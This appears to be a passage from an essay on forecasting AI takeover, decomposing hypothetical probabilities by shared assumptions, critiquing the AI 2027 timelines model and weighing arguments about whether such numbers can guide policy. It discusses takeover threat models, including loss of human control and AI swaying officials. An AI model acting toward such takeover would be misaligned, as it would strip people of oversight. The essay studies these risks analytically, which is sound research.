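The invented forecast in the first section gave 16% to AGI soon, 5% to AGI hard and 2% to a non-AGI takeover, all by the end of 2050. Suppose the forecaster is mainly unsure whether automated AI research will keep speeding up progress or run into diminishing returns, and gives the speedup a 50% chance of continuing.

| | If research sustains itself | If it doesn't | Forecast |
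|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| AGI hard | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Non-AGI takeover | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Total** | **40%** | **6%** | **23%** |
| AGI soon's share of the total | 75% | 33% | 70% |

The last column follows from the law of total probability. For AGI soon it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%.

Assuming that AI research sustains itself raises the probability of AGI soon the most, because an early AGI would have to improve very quickly to take over soon after it arrived. It raises the probability of AGI hard less, since self-sustaining research would tend to bring AGI forward to before 2032. A takeover without AGI doesn't involve self-improving research, so the assumption doesn't change its probability.

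If evidence refuted the assumption, the total would fall from 23% to 6% and the three shares would become equal. If evidence confirmed it, the total would rise to 40%. Either way, nobody would have learned anything new about AI systems' goals or how to control them.

Evidence usually makes an assumption more or less likely without settling it. If h is the probability that research sustains itself, the probability of AGI soon is 2% + 28% × h, and the total probability is 6% + 34% × h.

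| Probability of the assumption | Total | AGI soon's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 33% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 51% |
| 25% | 14.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 23% | 70% |
| 100% | 40% | 75% |

Even a forecaster who gives the assumption only a 10% chance of being true assigns more than half of the danger to AGI soon. A large share is therefore a reason to look for an assumption behind it, but it is weak evidence of how firmly the forecaster believes that assumption.

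This assumption is worth testing directly, because settling it would raise or lower the total by 17 percentage points. Testing could start with the rate of efficiency progress, which Tadepalli found accounted for more of the uncertainty about a software explosion than all the other inputs combined. Policy could also affect whether the assumption comes true. In Tadepalli's model, holding the efficiency return at or below 1 prevents an explosion however fast AI's capability improves. That would mean lowering the return by about 6% if it is at the central estimate of 1.07, but by 60% if it is at 2.52, the top of the 95% interval, so a government would need better data before setting such a limit.

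The same three published figures, 16%, 5% and 2%, can also come from different beliefs. Byrnes thinks self-improvement plays only a small part in a late takeoff, so someone who agrees with him might give AGI hard 5% whether or not research sustains itself. If it turned out that research does not sustain itself, that person's total would fall to 9%, and AGI hard would account for more than half of it.

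### When every pathway needs the same thing

Even when a forecaster spreads probability evenly, the pathways can still share an assumption, and a mistake about it would affect every estimate. Suppose a second forecaster gives 8% to AGI soon, 8% to AGI hard and 7% to a non-AGI takeover, again 23% in total. This forecaster thinks all three depend on whether people can keep control of AI systems that outperform them at planning or persuasion, and sees a 50% chance that people can't.

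| | If people can't keep control | If they can | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 15% | 1% | 8% |
| AGI hard | 15% | 1% | 8% |
| Non-AGI takeover | 13% | 1% | 7% |
| **Total** | **43%** | **3%** | **23%** |

Good evidence that people can keep control would cut the total from 23% to 3%, a bigger fall than in the uneven forecast. But the shares would hardly change, because each pathway has about a third of the total in every column. Someone who looked only at the shares would miss the dependence.

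The forecast would look the same if each pathway instead depended on its own independent assumption, each with a 50% chance of being true. Refuting the assumption behind AGI soon would then lower the total only to 16%. The chance that all three assumptions are false would be one in eight, compared with one in two if the pathways share a single assumption.

Some dependence of this kind follows from the definition of a takeover, which is that people have lost control and can't regain it.

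### What the published forecasts share

The table below compares the main cases. The last column gives the finding that seems likely to change each case most, judging by how each forecaster built the numbers.

| Case | What it divides | What the parts have in common | Most important finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The time until AI automates coding, and the time from there to superintelligence | How much AI helps AI research | Whether the measured speed-up of research keeps growing |
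| Tadepalli | Simulated cases, according to whether capability and efficiency improve fast enough | Growth in research effort, and how quickly ideas get harder to find | How fast efficiency is improving at leading companies |
| Byrnes | The wait for a new approach, and the jump after it | The belief that language models lack a simple core algorithm | Whether a language model can learn and build on truly new concepts |
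| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AGI by 2043, into ten steps | How much computation it takes to replace a worker | The cost of running such a system |
| Bates's survey | Catastrophe after AGI, into six steps | Each person's general view of how controllable AI is | Whether safety methods keep working on much more capable systems |
| Takeover without AGI | Ways that people could lose control to less general systems | How long dangerous systems exist before AGI | Whether AI can lastingly sway officials who rely on its advice |
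| 2021 survey of researchers | An assumed catastrophe, into scenarios | Whether AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended | Whether developers can reliably prevent this |
| LEAP panel | Risk, by how capable AI is in 2030 | How well governments and society adapt | Whether AI reaches the rapid scenario |
| Scott Alexander | The date of AGI, and the gaps after it | Self-improvement and the supply of computing power | Whether a shortage of chips limits automated research |
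| Christiano's revenue test | Sudden and gradual takeoff | What each view implies about earnings before takeoff | Whether revenue reaches trillions of dollars before a takeoff |

The results from the AI Futures Project, Tadepalli and Alexander all depend heavily on whether AI research can keep accelerating once AI does most of it, and all three use METR's time horizons. If they agree, that is weaker support than three separate lines of evidence would be, and a forecaster who averages them counts the same assumption three times.

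Byrnes and the ten-step forecast are further apart on how much computation advanced AI needs. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Kokotajlo recalls looking into the ten-step forecast, by Ted Sanders, and finding a median estimate that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. Byrnes thinks human-level AI could run on one gaming graphics card. A discovery that human-level AI needs little computation would therefore raise the ten-step forecast's probability and also support Byrnes, who expects a sudden takeoff, while proof that it needs a huge amount would lower that probability and count against Byrnes's view.

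A forecast can also do fairly well overall while its main assumption does badly. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, noted that *AI 2027*'s forecasters had judged progress to be about 65% as fast as they predicted, but had estimated that the speed-up of AI research due to AI was only 17% of what they had predicted by that point. Second Thoughts considered this speed-up the most important part of the forecast. METR's October 2026 assessment, which suggested that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, is much more favourable to the assumption. The overall score alone would not have shown the early weakness or how much the later measurement mattered.

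### A procedure for finding the assumption

The same steps work for any forecast of the pathways.

1. Define the partition, including the closing date, the definition of AGI and what counts as losing control. Write down a direct estimate for each pathway before doing anything else.
2. List what would have to be true for each pathway to happen, and mark every claim that appears more than once.
3. For each main assumption, estimate every pathway twice, first imagining that the assumption has turned out true and then that it has turned out false. Skipping this act of imagination is what causes the multiple-stage fallacy.
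4. Give the assumption a probability and combine the two sets of estimates with the law of total probability.
5. Compare the result with the direct estimates from the start.

A mismatch at the last step is useful. If p is the direct estimate for a pathway, and a and b are the estimates with the assumption true and false, the forecaster is implicitly giving the assumption a probability of

h = (p − b) / (a − b).

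Suppose the forecaster in the first table had given 16% for AGI soon and 3% for AGI hard. The first number implies that the shared assumption has a probability of (16 − 2)/(30 − 2), or 50%. The second implies (3 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 17%. The assumption can't have both probabilities, so at least one estimate has to change. It is better to revise the estimate with the least support than to average the two probabilities, which would hide the inconsistency.

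Two main assumptions produce four cases, and the forecaster has to estimate how likely each case is. Suppose A is the assumption that automated research sustains itself, B is the assumption that people can't keep control of much more capable systems, and each has a probability of 50%.

| | Fast takeover by the end of 2050 | Chance if A and B are independent | Chance if they are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
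| A and B | 70% | 25% | 40% |
| Only A | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Only B | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Neither | 2% | 25% | 40% |
| **Total probability of a fast takeover** | | **23%** | **31%** |

In both columns, A and B each have a 50% chance of being true. The total rises by eight points only because they are more likely to be true together. There is some reason to expect this, since rapid research leaves people less time to check each new system. But fast progress in AI research could also make them less likely to be true together, if it produced better methods of control.

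### When the assumptions decide the answer

This procedure can't correct a model whose structure already determines the answer. Critics said this of the original *AI 2027* timelines model. The model extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of coding tasks it can complete, and in many runs each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. These times form the same series as Good's rounds of redesign, so if the first doubling takes five months, AI reaches an infinite time horizon after 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The present time horizon doesn't enter the calculation. The blogger titotal pointed out that the predicted date therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is now, which seems absurd. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, starting from 15 minutes or from 15 nanoseconds. It leaves out any help that AI gives to research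 along the way.

| Present time horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20 years | 4.1 years |

On the accelerating curve, assuming today's AI is 60 billion times worse delays the result by only a year, so the date depends mostly on the choice of curve rather than on measurements of AI.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo accept the algebra but reject the test. They think the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If the present horizon were much shorter, AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve, so the first doubling should take longer. They would therefore shift the whole curve to a later date instead of changing only its starting height.

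That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that the curve bends upwards. The forecasters agree that the data can't show this either, because many curves fit the past results. They rely mainly on two arguments. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The other is that long tasks all need similar skills, such as making plans, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires more of those general skills, so an AI that acquires them should improve at many long tasks at once.

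The first argument depends on measuring tasks by how long people take to do them. Some critics mean a task's inherent difficulty, such as its number of steps, and by that measure there may always be tasks too hard even for a superintelligence. The second argument is plausible but leaves open when the bend should become noticeable. Lifland guesses that this happens somewhere between tasks that take people weeks and tasks that take months, and he found that the model's curve bent too sharply at short horizons to match his intuitions.

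The forecasters originally gave the accelerating curve a weight of 45%, and by December 2025 they thought it should have been higher. They also paid titotal and another critic $500 each for finding errors. With Lifland's inputs, correcting the errors and weaknesses moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A correction that large reflects badly on the model, but it doesn't support the charge that the model's assumptions alone determined the result, because fixing a single bug accounted for nine months of the change.

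The later AI Futures Model avoids part of the problem by giving the bend a range of values. But as METR noted, varying the number that controls the bend could still move the arrival of an automated coder by two decades. A range of inputs also can't make up for a mechanism that the model leaves out. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* looks for the assumptions that the scenario depends on most, and for signs that would test them. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, resembles the Baumol effect in that the slow part of a job limits how much the whole job can speed up. Finding out whether the slow part of AI research also shrinks takes evidence from the world, because simulations can't test an answer that their model already assumes.

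### Are such probabilities any use for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). They argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no basis a sceptic would have to accept, and their argument also applies to takeover. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. But they think a government that burdens people, for example by restricting openly released AI models, owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's guess can't provide one.

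They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past AI takeovers. Physicists can estimate the risk from asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a theory of AI progress and governance that would allow a similar estimate. The third way is judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

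A good track record wouldn't settle which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second badly overstates rare risks. Under the usual scoring rules, showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion. Averaging many people's estimates doesn't remove a bias they share, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

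One reply is that precaution doesn't need a precise number. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautionary measures. This helps if everyone agrees that the risk is at least 1%. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that, and their example of imaginary forecasters shows why we can't use track records to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

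A better reply is that declining to give a number doesn't avoid making a forecast. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. Ignoring AGI as too speculative amounts to assuming that it is far away, while avoiding all costly commitments amounts to assuming that it may be near. "Extreme uncertainty" also implies a probability, which depends on what the phrase means. An equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years implies a 0.5% chance by the end of 2031, and giving some weight to what AI companies expect implies a much higher one.

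The same point applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They think restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that uncertainty applies to this claim too, so they can't be confident of it either. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

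Numbers also make disagreements easier to examine. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus gives an example in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. Another puts the risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. If the attack happened, the first would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the second already thought the attack was likely.

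The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a risk of one in a thousand, implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated risk of one in a million. With that total and a 1% chance of the attack, the estimate after the attack can't exceed one in 10,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" but would become "more worrying".

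The estimates in the first table could be consistent and still be far from the truth, though, and here Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right. Their objection applies less to whether automated research sustains itself than to whether AI then takes control. They accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because forecasters can build a record on those. Self-sustaining automated research is such a milestone, with a probability near the middle of the scale and evidence arriving every few months. Forecasters have no such record for the chance that AI then takes control, which supplies the 40% and the 6%. The two groups in METR's small forecasting study likewise differed far more about extreme events than about whether AI progress would accelerate.

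Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk has no baseline without countermeasures, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. With asteroids, people can estimate the risk as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then ask how much deflection helps. A single probability of AI takeover, even an accurate one, includes guesses about what companies and governments will do. A policymaker needs two probabilities, one with a proposed policy and one without it, and can get them by treating the policy as an assumption in the procedure above.

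The split between testable and untestable parts also suggests how a government might act on the first table without trusting every number in it. It could adopt policies that would be worthwhile at 6%, and prepare more costly ones to use only if measurements showed that automated research was sustaining itself. It could start by requiring companies to report how quickly their systems are becoming more efficient, which is fairly cheap and would help show whether the more costly policies were needed.
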